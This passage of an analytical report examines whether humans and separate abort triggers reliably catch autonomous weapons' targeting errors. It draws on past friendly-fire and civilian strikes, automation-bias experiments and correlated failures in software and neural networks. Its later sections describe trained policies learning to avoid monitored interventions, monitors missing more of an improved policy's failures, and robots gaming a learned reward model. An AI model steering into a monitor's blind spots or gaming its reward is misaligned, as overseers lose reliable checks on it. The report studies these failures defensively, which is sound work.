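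The operators could at least have considered how rare real missiles were. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles during the invasion. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, put coalition aircraft sorties at about 41,000. If the system mistook only 1 in 5,000 of those flights for a missile, it would produce about eight false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly half of the missile icons would be wrong. A crew can't work this out in a minute, but training could have taught them to expect so many false alarms.

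According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air. The briefing also called for controllers to be able to talk directly to aircraft. A pilot's voice on the radio would have been a fully separate source of data, because it depends on neither the Patriot's radar nor the aircraft's IFF unit.

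Supporters of human judgment can fairly cite this case too. According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their crews should have had a larger role in choosing targets. But a larger role would have done little to help the Tornado's crew if the operators still saw only the icon and the missing reply.

### USS Vincennes

People can also be wrong when the machine gives them correct data. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship shot the airliner down seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board.

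The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's memories with the data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combat system. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian IFF code, but crew members had reported a descending aircraft with a military code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The investigators suspected that an operator had left the IFF reader pointed at the airport, where it picked up a reply from a military aircraft.

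After someone called out "F-14", others seem to have interpreted what they saw to match. The captain had less than four minutes between first noticing the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire. Fogarty's report suggests that stress and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role.

In this case, Aegis supplied the right altitude and code, but the crew had to work out what kind of aircraft it was. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) overstates what the system did in saying that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the answer.

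The machine made no wrong suggestion to the Vincennes crew, but they misread the data anyway. Their errors had a different cause from a classifier's, which is what an engineer wants from a second channel. But their error rate was probably far higher than normal, with a gun battle going on outside. Any estimate of how often people misread a display in calm conditions would be too low for the moments when a weapon's operator has to judge.

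### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, US forces used as many as six drones to follow a white Toyota Corolla through Kabul for about eight hours. They believed that the driver was preparing another attack like the one three days earlier, when a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at the city's airport. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. A US strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

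An investigation by Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found that intelligence had warned of an attacker in a white Corolla, and that the team then took ordinary events, such as someone handing over a computer bag, as confirmation. Said attributed the strike to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. His review also found a child in the video about two minutes before the launch, although he said the child was easy to miss in real time.

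People, not software, chose the target. Those who decided to attack also had to notice any reason to stop, so in this report's terms they were both the policy and the abort trigger. Six drones gave them more data, but everyone who interpreted it started from the same belief about the driver, so a seventh would not have helped much.

Said recommended that strike teams counter confirmation bias, for example by assigning someone to challenge the team's conclusion. That person would need to form an independent view, perhaps by watching the video without knowing what the others believe. Someone who watches it that way may well correctly identify a man loading water containers into a car.

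### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice more than its reliability justifies. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that this bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how strongly advice influences people in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant looked at pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each one was friendly or hostile. An "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then gave a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change the answer.

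Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. After AI advice, the rate varied modestly with how much people knew about AI. Those with the least background switched about 20% of the time, those with a moderate amount 25%, and those with the most 16%. These figures include people who switched from a wrong answer to the right one, so they don't measure how often advice misled people.

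The 2026 paper by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin comes closer to that. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it in an estimated 8.3% of trials and civilians in 18.2%. These are the relevant rates for an abort trigger. The lower rates of 3.9% for cadets and 9% for civilians appear to count every round with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

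Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Judging by the number of trials, this figure seems to include cases in which the advice matched the person's first answer and there was nothing to change. If so, the true rate of algorithm aversion is probably much lower.

We can turn the cadets' results into a very rough conditional miss rate. In practice rounds without a time limit, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. Suppose their first answers were equally good in the real rounds. When the AI was wrong, 23% of the cadets would already have been wrong too, and another 8% would have switched to the wrong answer:

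0.23 + 0.08 = 0.31

If a weapon made 100 wrong attacks, a judge like this would let about 31 continue. Eliminating automation bias would still leave 23, because most of the misses would come from the judge's own mistakes. The civilians got only 52% right in practice, barely better than chance. Real operators would know their targets better than either group, but the cadets were also working at a computer for a small course bonus, and were not under fire.

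The experiment probably understates the effect of a labelled video, because every participant committed to an answer before hearing the advice. It also couldn't show what people do when a machine fails to warn them. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 with 80 students in a simulated flight task. When an automated aid failed to report an event, students with the aid missed it about 41% of the time. Students without it, who had to watch the instruments themselves, missed the same events about 3% of the time.

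More accurate machines can make this worse. According to a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more of these errors with aids that are consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varies. If a weapon's policy is wrong in 1% of attacks, an operator who judges 20 attacks has only an 18% chance of seeing at least one error, and so learns from experience that approving is nearly always right.

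Airports have a similar problem with X-ray screeners, who rarely see a real weapon, so they insert false images of weapons into the scans. A military could insert wrong labels into an operator's training in the same way and measure how many the operator catches. It could also require the operator to judge a picture before seeing its label. Both measures take time, and saving time is often the reason for using AI to find targets.

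### Whether people can check targets in time

Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), apparently the notice for the same hearing, lists a Human Rights Watch witness among others and includes Kramer's article on the Zaporizhzhia strike in the record.

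Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an armed force that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets can't use lack of time to excuse skipping the precautions the law requires. But Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, has praised Maven, the military's main AI targeting system, for cutting the time needed to coordinate targeting in the war against Iran. He told a House committee in May that engineers had built Maven around the way people make decisions, and that its tools "amplify human judgment".

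Both could be right, depending on which tasks the software speeds up. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit with Maven and 20 people performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000. For the same number of targets, each person handles 100 times as many. If each target used to get five hours of staff time, it now gets three minutes. That may be plenty if software has taken over copying coordinates between systems, but it is very little if the five hours included looking for reasons not to strike.

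Public evidence on how carefully operators review a system's suggested targets is thin and disputed. Just Security cites reports that Israeli operators often treated the output of Lavender, a system that suggested people as targets, as if it were a human decision. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that the operators had only seconds to decide are probably incorrect.

A strike in Syria during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi shows how a software suggestion can reach a human judge. Most surveillance was focused on his compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the Maven software detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat says that they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim of civilian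 harm. The software may have correctly detected a vehicle, but someone still had to judge who was in it during a raid, with most of the other cameras pointed elsewhere.

The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, which two Democrats and a Republican introduced in the House of Representatives on 17 July, would put human oversight or approval of lethal force into law (Axios, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, 2026). The Pentagon's directive calls only for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Under the bill, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets independently for the first five years, with a source that doesn't use AI.

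The second requirement is more useful for preventing common-mode failure, but its value largely depends on what counts as a source. An analyst who watches the same video without software would add a different interpretation of the same data, while an observer on the ground would add both different data and a different interpretation. The bill also exempts missile defence, so it would not have applied to the Patriots. The exemption is reasonable because a crew may have less than a minute before an incoming missile hits them.

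### Approval, veto and the lost link

A human judge who isn't on board the weapon needs a radio link, so the designer has to decide what the weapon does when the link fails. There are two basic rules. Under "stop unless approved", the weapon attacks only after a person has agreed. Under "continue unless stopped", it attacks by itself while a person watches and can veto.

Let q be the probability that the link is down when the judge needs it. With a working link, the judge fails to stop a share m of wrong attacks and wrongly stops a share f of permitted ones. If the link fails equally often in both kinds of attack, the rules give:

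| Rule | Wrong attacks that go ahead | Permitted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stop unless approved | (1 − q) × m | q + (1 − q) × f |
| Continue unless stopped | q + (1 − q) × m | (1 − q) × f |

With m at 20% and f at 5%, the two rules perform equally well if the link never fails. If it fails 30% of the time, 14% of wrong attacks go ahead under the approval rule and 44% under the veto rule. The approval rule also stops 33.5% of permitted attacks, compared with 3.5% for the veto rule. If jamming blocks the link 90% of the time, 92% of wrong attacks go ahead under the veto rule.

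In the earlier example of 10,000 attacks, of which 100 are wrong, choosing approval over veto when the link fails 30% of the time prevents 30 wrong attacks but also stops 2,970 permitted ones. That is 99 permitted attacks stopped for each wrong one, compared with about 29 for the second sensor that could abort on its own. The ratio is so high because link failure doesn't depend on whether the target is right, so it stops the same proportion of permitted and wrong attacks. A military under pressure will be tempted to switch to the veto rule for this reason.

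Even with a perfect link, the veto is probably weaker than these figures suggest. A distracted operator causes a false abort under the approval rule but lets the attack continue under the veto rule. The students in the 1999 experiment missed many events that their aid failed to report.

The veto also has a deadline. Suppose a drone flying at 30 metres per second shows its operator a clear view of the target from 100 metres away. It will reach the target in 3.3 seconds. The video and the command might each take a quarter of a second to travel, and Technology and Society puts the lag between seeing and acting at half a second. That leaves the operator 2.3 seconds to decide whether the object is a tractor. Under the approval rule, the drone can circle at a distance until somebody answers.

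An approval can become outdated, though. A low-flying drone often loses its link behind buildings or hills late in its flight, when its camera has the closest view of the target. The designer could make each approval expire after, for example, five seconds. In that time the drone flies 150 metres and a pedestrian walks 7. A shorter limit would protect the pedestrian better but cause more false aborts. The operator could also keep a veto after approving, which has no drawback while the link holds. If the link drops, the expiry time still limits how long the approval lasts.

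If an opponent jams both the operator's link and the satellite signal, a weapon that continues unless stopped loses its human judge just as its position estimate starts to drift. A weapon under the approval rule would break off instead, provided the code that checks for approval still works.

Neither rule can work on a weapon without a radio. The Insider reports that Ukrainian experts found no remote-control antennas on other Russian drones that carried the Nvidia minicomputer. A drone without a radio has no control link to jam, which is a large part of the military appeal of autonomy. The last human judgment on such a weapon comes before launch, when nobody can yet see who will be beside the target.

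## How often separate perception systems make the same mistake

Advocates and sceptics of separate channels disagree about the conditional miss rate, which is how often the second channel is wrong when the first is wrong. Advocates expect it to be close to zero, while sceptics expect the scenes that fool one channel to fool the other as well. Researchers have measured rates of this kind since the 1980s, first for ordinary software and later for neural networks.

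### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. The program, a small part of a missile defence system, read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th, heavily tested program.

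Six of the programs never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07%, and the worst program failed in just under 1% of tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if programs with the same failure rates had failed independently. In two of those tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs of programs failed together far more often than chance predicts. Program 8 failed 323 times, and program 20, written at the other university, failed in every one of those tests. Suppose program 8 steered a weapon and program 20 were its abort trigger. Tested alone, the trigger would fail less than once in 1,000 tests, but its conditional miss rate would be 100%. Other pairs were close to independent. Program 22, the least reliable of all, failed together with program 6 in 15 tests, where chance predicts 11.

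Some of the shared mistakes were ordinary gaps in reasoning. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle at one of them, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those tests. About half of the 45 faults in the experiment involved two or more programs.

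Programs with the same fault don't always fail on the same tests. Four students wrote programs that compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which causes errors when the computer rounds the numbers. This fault made each program fail between 71 and 206 times, but two or more of them failed together on only eight tests.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that the experiment also shows a benefit from separate channels. If three of the programs vote, the average trio is about ten times as reliable as the average single program, although some trios are worse than some single programs. The paper also describes a 1985 experiment by Anderson and colleagues that used professional programmers. In that experiment, a second version masked about 70% of the first version's failures, a conditional miss rate of about 30%.

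A cheaper approach is to run the same program again on a slightly different input, as a drone's classifier does with each new camera frame. Ammann and Knight tried this with the programs from the 1986 experiment. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the chance that a program failed again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. A second frame may therefore correct an error caused by a momentary reflection, but it probably won't help with a tractor that looks like a tank from every angle.

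### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of writing several versions of a program, rejected the result. He and his former students objected that the programmers were students on a class project, that the problem was small and that the testing was inadequate. They argued that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults, and that their own study of six programs had found very few identical faults.

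In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that their critics could not tell how often programs fail together by counting identical faults. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, even in unrelated parts of the code. The six-program study did not test for independence, and its 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ.

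They also cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs and 921,000 tests, whose results were inconsistent with independence too. John Kelly, one of the critics, belonged to the group that ran the experiment.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for the problem they studied, and their evidence for that is strong. It is weaker evidence about professional teams, because all of these experiments used students and short programs. In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005), Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the correlation of faults debatable.

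The question has become practical again because language models now write extra versions of a program for very little money, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes. But Rovai's test with the satellite catalogues showed that cheaply produced versions don't necessarily differ from one another.

### Why separate development is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why programs fail together even if their authors never communicate. Imagine all the programs that teams might write for a task. Let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x, which we can call the difficulty of x. Two teams that work separately each draw a program at random from this pool, so the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all inputs gives:

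P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The last step holds because variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. The first term on the right is the p-squared figure that advocates of separate channels use. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in practice is equally difficult. Otherwise, the probability that separately built programs fail together is higher than p-squared.

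Suppose that 2% of the scenes a weapon meets are hard, such as a vehicle half hidden by trees at dusk, and that each channel fails in 50% of them. The other 98% are easy, and each channel fails in only 0.1% of those:

average failure rate = 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.011

P(both fail) = 0.02 × 0.5² + 0.98 × 0.001² = 0.005

In 10,000 attacks, the policy makes about 110 errors and the trigger misses 50 of them. If the two systems failed independently, the trigger would miss about one. It misses 46% of the policy's errors, even though it fails in only 1.1% of scenes overall, because those errors are concentrated in hard scenes. Hard scenes make up 2% of all scenes but 91% of those where the policy fails, and the trigger fails in about half of all hard scenes.

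The example also suggests that engineers should focus on the hard scenes. If they eliminated every error in the easy scenes, about 50 wrong attacks would still get through. If they halved both channels' failure rates in the hard scenes, the number would fall to about 12.

The formula gives an average over all the pairs teams might build, so a particular pair can do much better or much worse, as programs 8 and 20 did. Developers of ordinary software can't measure θ, because they would need many separately written programs. θ is easier to measure for neural networks, since an engineer can train dozens of small ones and count how many fail on each picture.

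### Channels that find different scenes hard

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both channels come from the same pool, so that what is hard for one is hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the developers use different methods, each with its own difficulty function. For a camera channel A and a thermal channel B, the result becomes:

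P(both fail) = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if the same scenes tend to be hard for both channels. It is negative if scenes that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, in which case the two fail together less often than independent channels would.

The table uses the numbers from the last example but varies how many of the camera's hard scenes are also hard for the thermal channel.

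| Hard scenes that both channels share | Unstopped wrong attacks in 10,000 | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 46% |
| Half | 25 | 23% |
| One in ten | 5.2 | 4.7% |
| None | 0.2 | 0.2% |

If the two channels failed independently, 1.2 attacks would go unstopped. Fewer would go unstopped only if the channels shared less than 2% of their hard scenes. But a pair that shares 10% still leaves far fewer unstopped attacks than a pair that shares them all, so different sensors can be worth having even if their failures are not independent.

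Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system. Littlewood and Miller found a positive covariance in the data from the 1986 experiment and a negative one in an experiment with planted errors, which the later review calls rather contrived.

Sensors that rely on different physics are less likely to be disabled by the same physical cause, but the review also warns that the software behind them won't necessarily fail independently. If a person is lying under dense bushes, for example, the camera captures few useful pixels and the thermal imager only a few warm patches, too little for either model to identify the person reliably. A second method can also be so much less reliable than the first that it cancels the benefit of using a different one. This could happen if engineers have a million colour photographs of vehicles but only a few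 thousand thermal ones.

### Why a hardware beta factor says little about recognition

Safety engineers often summarise common-mode failure with the beta factor (β), the share of failures with a common cause. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, found 20 versions of the model. Some estimate β from records of past failures, others from experts' scores of the system's defences against shared causes.

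The IEC 61508 checklist uses the second approach, with 37 questions. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) adds 33 more. The combined list covers, for instance, whether the channels' cables run separately, whether their electronics sit on different circuit boards, whether their sensors use different physical principles and whether different people maintain each channel. A drone could score well on all of these questions and still have two classifiers trained on the same mislabelled photographs.

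Recognition errors also depend much more on the scene than on the equipment. In the example where both channels share all their hard scenes, the beta factor is about 45%, but it would be close to zero if the same weapon flew only over easy scenes. A checklist that a developer fills in once, at the factory, can't account for that difference.

### Neural networks trained apart

Measurements on neural networks allow a direct comparison. If two channels have the same error rate, the beta factor equals the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The conditional miss rate is then:

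correlation + (1 − correlation) × error rate

The 2021 paper *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* measured the correlation between errors in pairs of small image classifiers. The classifiers either recognised handwritten letters or sorted tiny colour pictures into ten classes of animals and vehicles. The researchers varied whether the two networks in a pair shared training data, architecture and the method of setting their initial weights.

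When two networks had the same training data, the correlation between their errors was about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for pictures, and changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference. Using separate training data reduced the correlation to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for pictures. So even when the networks shared no training data, architecture or initial weights, the second one also erred on about 62% of the letters and 77% of the pictures that the first got wrong. If their errors had been independent, those figures would have been 10% and 34%.

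These figures count every case in which both networks were wrong, even if they chose different wrong labels, so they somewhat overstate how often a target-class trigger would fail along with the policy. If the policy mistakes a tractor for a tank and the trigger mistakes it for a bus, the trigger still stops the attack. This does not apply to a civilian detector, because it can miss someone only by reporting "no person".

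The researchers also sorted the inputs into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were. The correlation fell to about 0.25 in the most uncertain group but was close to 1 in the most confident groups, so when both networks were confident and one was wrong, the other was nearly always wrong too. A second network is therefore unlikely to catch many of the confident mistakes that a confidence threshold lets through. The result also suggests that the difficulty of the inputs doesn't fully explain the shared mistakes, because under Eckhardt and Lee's model the correlation should disappear among inputs of equal difficulty. However, a network's uncertainty is only a rough measure of difficulty.

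Next, the researchers trained pairs of networks with a penalty for making the same errors. A strong penalty reduced the correlation for letters to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point.

Giving the networks different inputs reduced the correlation between their errors most. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.24. All five were still wrong on about 3% of the digits, roughly 30 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The researchers caution that different viewing angles are only a simplified version of different sensors, so the result doesn't directly apply to a camera paired with a radar.

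When two channels' errors are correlated, adding the second can reduce unstopped errors by at most a factor of one divided by the correlation, however rare each channel's errors become. The limit is about 1.7 for a correlation of 0.6 and about 4 for 0.24. A hundredfold reduction requires a correlation of 0.01 or less.

These networks were tiny even by the standards of 2021, and they made far more errors than a modern detector would on the same tasks, so their correlations are poor estimates for a current weapon. They do show that networks with separate data and designs can still share most of their errors.

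### Better models and shared training

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when both company and architecture differed.

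The 60% figure doesn't apply to weapons, because it comes from written questions and measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. The finding about accuracy is more relevant because it plausibly holds for vision too. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes on easy pictures, so more of their remaining errors come from pictures that are blurred, ambiguous or mislabelled, which are hard for every model.

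Shared training could make this worse. Engineers often start with a large vision model trained by someone else on general pictures, then adapt it with a smaller set of their own. If two suppliers adapt the same model, and it doesn't distinguish a boom from a gun barrel, both products may inherit the weakness. Pictures of some military vehicles are also scarce, so separate suppliers may well train on the same ones.

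Raphael Gontijo-Lopes, Yann Dauphin and Ekin Cubuk found in 2021 that image classifiers made less similar errors the more their training methods differed. Combining two models that were each right about 76.5% of the time on a standard set of photographs raised accuracy to 83.4%, which still left about one picture in six wrong. A designer who wants two models to make different mistakes should therefore probably change how the second one learns, for example from captions instead of category labels, before changing its number of layers.

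Neural networks may share more errors with one another than with people. In 2020, Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann showed the same pictures to people and to image classifiers. Classifiers with very different architectures made remarkably similar errors, but the overlap between people's errors and the classifiers' was little more than expected by chance. This supports using a human judge, at least one who hasn't seen the machine's label. The advantage may be shrinking, since Geirhos and colleagues reported a year later that models trained on much larger sets of pictures made errors more like those of people.

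### What to measure on military scenes

Error rates for each sensor alone can't show how often two sensors fail together. If a camera misses 20% of the people in a set of scenes and a thermal imager misses 10%, the share missed by both could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. To find the actual share, researchers have to compare the misses person by person. They can do this for pedestrians on roads with public data such as the KAIST collection from South Korea, which contains about 95,000 matched pairs of colour and thermal images taken from a car by day and night. But the results may not apply to drones, whose images are taken from above, often through smoke, and show people who may be trying to hide.

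A useful military test would fly both channels over the same tanks, tractors, ambulances and volunteers, in different weather and at different times of day. The testers would need a separate record of what was there, such as data from satellite trackers on the vehicles and volunteers. If they labelled the scenes from the drone's own pictures, they would miss a person hidden behind a van, just as both channels did, and would count the scene as a success.

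Testers would then count how often the abort trigger failed to activate in scenes where the policy chose a wrong attack. They should count each approach to a target once, because 300 frames of the same tractor are not independent tests. They should report results by type of scene, so that a commander who expects fog or dense woodland doesn't rely on an average from clear days over open fields.

The testers also have to report false aborts at the same setting. Suppose the policy gets 100 of 10,000 attacks wrong, and the trigger stops 5% of the permitted ones. With a conditional miss rate of 5%, the trigger stops 95 wrong attacks and 495 permitted ones, or about 5 permitted attacks for each wrong one. With a rate of 60%, it stops only 40 wrong attacks, or about 12 permitted attacks for each wrong one. A miss rate near 5% would strongly support separate sensors, while one near 60% would favour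 limits on where and when the weapon may attack, since those work even when every channel makes the same mistake.

Testers should have human operators judge the same scenes with and without the machine's label, to replace the rough estimate from the West Point cadets. If trained operators missed 30% of the policy's wrong attacks and a thermal trigger missed 10%, the trigger would be the better check. Testers could also compare which attacks each missed, to show how much a commander would gain by using both.

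## How training and opponents make failures coincide

Test flights measure the conditional miss rate for one version of the policy, in scenes that nobody arranged to defeat it. Developers then keep training the policy, which tends to remove the errors that the abort trigger catches and leave those it misses. Opponents learn what the weapon looks for and search for the same gaps to exploit. The conditional miss rate can therefore rise after the tests, even if nobody changes the trigger.

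### What training removes first

Suppose a policy creates 100 hazardous situations in a set of simulated missions, and the trigger stops 90 of them. The developer then trains the policy further, with a penalty for every abort. The policy learns to avoid 80 of those 90 situations. The other 10 were never penalized, so only 2 of them disappear, by chance.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
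| Situations the trigger stops | 90 | 10 |
| Situations it misses | 10 | 8 |
| Conditional miss rate | 10% | 44% |

The weapon is slightly safer, since 8 wrong attacks go ahead instead of 10. But a developer who applied the old 10% miss rate to the 18 remaining situations would expect about 2 wrong attacks.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves an extreme version of this result. Under certain conditions, if interventions are strictly penalized, the best policy never causes one. If such a policy still made wrong attacks, the abort trigger would miss all of them.

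A fall in aborts isn't enough to determine what the policy has learned. In a simulated landing task in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), two learning algorithms avoided interventions, one by landing successfully and the other by staying away from the ground.

### A monitor that stayed the same while the driver learned

The miss rate can rise even without a penalty for aborts. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved a copy at five stages of training. They paired each copy with the same monitor, which triggered emergency braking before a likely collision. The monitor had its own lidar and used no machine learning, which is roughly the separation that advocates of separate channels recommend.

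Each copy drove 2,400 test trips without the monitor, at four levels of traffic, until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the trips with the monitor allowed to brake in the last two seconds before each crash. These are the averages over the four traffic levels:

| Stage of training | Crashes per km without monitor | Crashes per km with monitor | Share of crashes the monitor missed |
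|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 30% |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 42% |

The driver at stage 5 was the safest by itself, with 31% fewer crashes than at stage 2. But with the monitor, it crashed 13% more often than the stage 2 driver did with the monitor. More of its remaining crashes were of kinds the monitor couldn't prevent. If the researchers had assumed that the monitor still worked as well as at stage 2, they would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre instead of the actual 0.174.

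The car was crude and, even at its best, crashed every few kilometres. Training from stage 1 to stage 2 didn't weaken the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues claim only to have shown that the effect can occur, not that it is common, and they suggest that future work should test whether using the monitor's alerts in training would make the problem worse.

A more recent experiment found a similar pattern in a simulated robot arm. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the arm had to place a cube in a tray, and a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, judged from a camera image whether the arm had succeeded. In one common failure, called a "hover", the arm never let go of the cube. Training used only successes that the simulator confirmed, so the judge did not influence training.

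The trained policy succeeded in 97.0% of attempts, compared with 66.8% for an untrained one, and undetected hovers fell from 5.0% of attempts to 0.9%. But the judge missed 50.0% of the trained policy's hovers, up from 31.1% of the untrained policy's. In a larger share of the trained policy's hovers, the cube hung below the rim of the tray, and the rim hid the gap beneath the cube from the camera. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it.

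Learning from successes explains only part of the rise. When Guan and colleagues refitted the policy to all its attempts, successful and failed, the judge already missed 41.4% of hovers, which suggests that part of the effect came from the simple controller they used. A weapon's policy might behave differently, but the geometry is similar, since a tray rim hides a gap much as a parked van hides a person.

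### When rewarding completed missions makes things worse

So far, training has reduced the number of undetected failures, at least compared with an untrained policy, but a reward for completed missions can increase that number. Suppose a weapon flies 1,000 simulated attacks, and civilians are near the target in 100 of them. For simplicity, assume there are no false aborts. On a high approach, the camera looks down behind parked vehicles, and the abort trigger misses 10 of those 100 cases. On a low approach, the vehicles hide more people, and the trigger misses 50.

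| Approach | Permitted attacks completed | Wrong attacks completed | Total completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 900 | 10 | 910 |
| Low | 900 | 50 | 950 |

If the policy earns one point for each completed attack and none for an abort, training will favour the low approach. The developer will see the completion rate rise from 91% to 95%, but all 40 extra completions are wrong attacks. This can happen even if the policy has no information about the trigger, because it only has to try both approaches and repeat the one that scores better.

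A weapon that plans its route in flight could make the same choice without further training. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that predict the results of their own actions, warns that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A planner that compares hundreds of routes and rejects those with a predicted abort may therefore pick one where people are present but its model fails to predict them.

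The closest experimental evidence comes from robots trained on a learned reward. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers, using a model called Robometer to score each attempt from video. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's record of the drawers instead, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6.

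The problem also appeared on a physical robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer's scores, and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

Robometer had looked reliable because it was good at telling successes from failures overall. Most failures were easy to recognise because they were clumsy attempts that opened nothing. Its scores were little better than chance at telling a success from an attempt that opened the wrong drawer. A model that scores a weapon's attacks could likewise look accurate because it recognises complete misses, yet still reward a hit on a tractor.

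Robometer was a reward model, not an abort trigger, so these figures don't measure how often a trigger would fail. But Luo and colleagues tested a check that may be useful before training. They scored the untrained policy's attempts and predicted trouble if wrong-object attempts scored higher than the attempts they might replace. The prediction was correct in all nine studies, although in two they made it after training. A check took at most 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run, but somebody had to know which object the robot had moved.

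### Keeping the trigger out of training

One remedy is to stop penalising aborts. In the first example, this would keep the miss rate at 10%, but all 100 hazardous situations would remain. Ten wrong attacks would go ahead instead of eight, and 80 more flights would end in an abort. The developer would have a better idea of how safe the weapon is, but the weapon would be slightly less safe. Even that benefit is uncertain, because the monitor in the driving simulation became less effective even with no such penalty.

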